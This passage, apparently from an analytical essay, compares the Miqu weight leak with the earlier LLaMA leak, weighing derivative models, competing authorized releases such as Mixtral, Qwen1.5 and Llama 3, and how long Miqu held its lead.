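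Several small companies took the risk of offering Miqu derivatives without a license. Backyard AI, which makes a chat program, put Senku in its official library. A MiquMaid model on the hosting service Replicate recorded about 14,100 runs (spuuntries, *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf*). Puter offers Midnight Miqu to programmers through an API, and its page, *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5*, describes the model as built from leaked weights. These services also offered many other models, so they gained some customers from the leak but did not depend on it. The missing license mainly kept out larger businesses and anyone who wanted to publish a serious model of their own.

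### The models that people were allowed to use

By the time Miqu leaked, the public already had much better models than it had before LLaMA. Mistral 7B was free for any use under the Apache 2.0 license. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model beat Llama 2 13B on every test they ran, and the 33B LLaMA at reasoning, mathematics and programming. By December 2023, developers had fine-tuned it into Zephyr, OpenChat, Starling and OpenHermes, all of which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) described as impressive for their size.

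Community work on LLaMA helped bring about Mistral 7B. In Gil's *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch said the company had noticed a community building on LLaMA-7B and concluded that the model "wasn't good enough". Mistral therefore chose the same size for its first release. Mensch did not mention the leak, and the community also included approved researchers. But hobbyists with leaked copies made up a large part of the demand he described, so the LLaMA leak may have contributed to the open alternatives that made the Miqu leak less important.

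Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B on 11 December 2023, 48 days before Miqu appeared. Each of its layers contains eight sets of weights, called experts, and the model uses two of them for each token. Because it uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time, it runs much faster than a 70B model on the same home computer. All the experts still have to fit in memory, which takes about 26 gigabytes at 4 bits. Mistral's models were the base for more than half of new derivatives that December. Alibaba had also published its first 72B Qwen model in November.

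| Authorized model | Release | Days after the leak | Main difference from Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | 48 days before | Slightly weaker in most early tests, but faster |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Early February 2024 | About 8 | Nearly the same size |
| Command R+ | Early April 2024 | About 67 | Larger; non-commercial license |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17 April 2024 | 80 | About twice as large |
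| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 81 | Better on harder tests; shorter context |

The safest choice for the end of Miqu's lead is the release of Llama 3 70B, which was the same size, ran in the same programs and scored clearly higher on the harder leaderboard. By that measure, Miqu led for 81 days, compared with 137 for the largest LLaMA. However, Llama 3 initially had a context window of only about 8,000 tokens, so people who used Midnight Miqu for long stories had a reason to keep it after April.

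For many purposes the lead was much shorter. Qwen1.5-72B came out about eight days after the leak, so if it counts as a match for Miqu, that is all the time the leak saved. It could also handle 32,000 tokens and allowed most commercial use. Wizwand's *Alignment on MT-Bench*, which gathers published results, lists scores out of 10 of 8.61 for Qwen1.5-72B's chat version, 8.66 for Mixtral 8x22B and 8.95 for Llama 3 70B, but none for Miqu. Infinimol reported that its later Miqu derivative came eighth on EQ-Bench and beat both Qwen1.5-72B and the original Miqu, which at least shows that those two models performed in the same range.

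Miqu saved no time for anyone who only wanted a capable assistant to fine-tune, because they could have used Mixtral 8x7B. People who wanted Mistral's best answers could pay for Mistral Medium through the API. Companies gained nothing from Miqu that they could safely sell, and Mixtral 8x22B soon gave them a stronger model under Apache 2.0. Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x22B* rates that model at 119 on an index that combines many tests, three points below the original GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* rates the smaller model at 113.

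The leak is also unlikely to have changed these dates. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 a week after the 28 January leak, so it must have finished training the model before then. Meta was developing Llama 3 for its own reasons. Mistral had been publishing some models and selling others since December, and Mensch said in the spring that more open models were on the way. The 81-day gap before Llama 3 therefore needs fewer caveats than the 137-day gap between the LLaMA leak and Llama 2, because the LLaMA leak may have influenced Llama 2's release.

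Ravenwolf himself moved from Miqu to better models. He last updated his Miqu merges in March 2024. Later that year he published compressed versions of Command R+ and Mistral Large, and on his page for the 103B Miqu he told visitors to use Mistral's "newer, better, official models".

### Why LLaMA had the larger effect

| | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| What leaked | Four base models | One model tuned to follow instructions |
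| Precision | 16 bits | 5 bits or fewer |
| Memory for the smallest usable version at first | About 4 GB | More than 25 GB |
| Documentation | A paper and working code | 491 bytes |
| Gain on MMLU over an earlier open base model | About 30 points over GPT-NeoX-20B | About 7 points over Llama 2 70B |
| Lead time | 63 to 137 days | None to 81 days |

The supply of good models explains most of the difference. In March 2023, LLaMA-65B was far ahead of any base model that the public could download, so people who didn't want to wait for Meta's approval had no comparable alternative. In January 2024, they could choose Mixtral, Llama 2 or Qwen. Miqu was usefully better than Llama 2, but few of the projects it made possible were impossible with Llama 2.

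Far more people knew how to fine-tune and run models when Miqu leaked in 2024 than when LLaMA did, and llama.cpp already supported Miqu's design. If the two leaks had been equally valuable, Miqu should have had more derivatives than LLaMA. Developers also had less to invent, because LLaMA had already prompted people to write programs for running models on home computers, and Miqu came in a format those programs could read. People had also looked for ways to extend LLaMA's context, while Miqu already had a context of 32,000 tokens.

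Size was probably the next most important factor. A 7B LLaMA fitted on an ordinary laptop, so students and casual users could try their own changes. People modifying Miqu had to buy expensive graphics cards or rent them, and many users could run it only slowly. Merging was popular partly because it required no training. Fine-tuning also added less to Miqu, which could already hold a conversation, than to LLaMA, which needed that step to become a chatbot.

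The quantized format delayed fine-tuning only briefly. 152334H's conversion took two days to appear, and fine-tuned models followed within another day. Hobbyists could work with Miqu despite its poor documentation because it had the same basic design as Llama 2. The lack of documentation was a bigger problem for research. Berkeley and Together had used Meta's paper to rebuild a small LLaMA under a free license, but Miqu Dev provided only a few lines about prompts, too little for anyone to repeat what Mistral had done to Llama 2.
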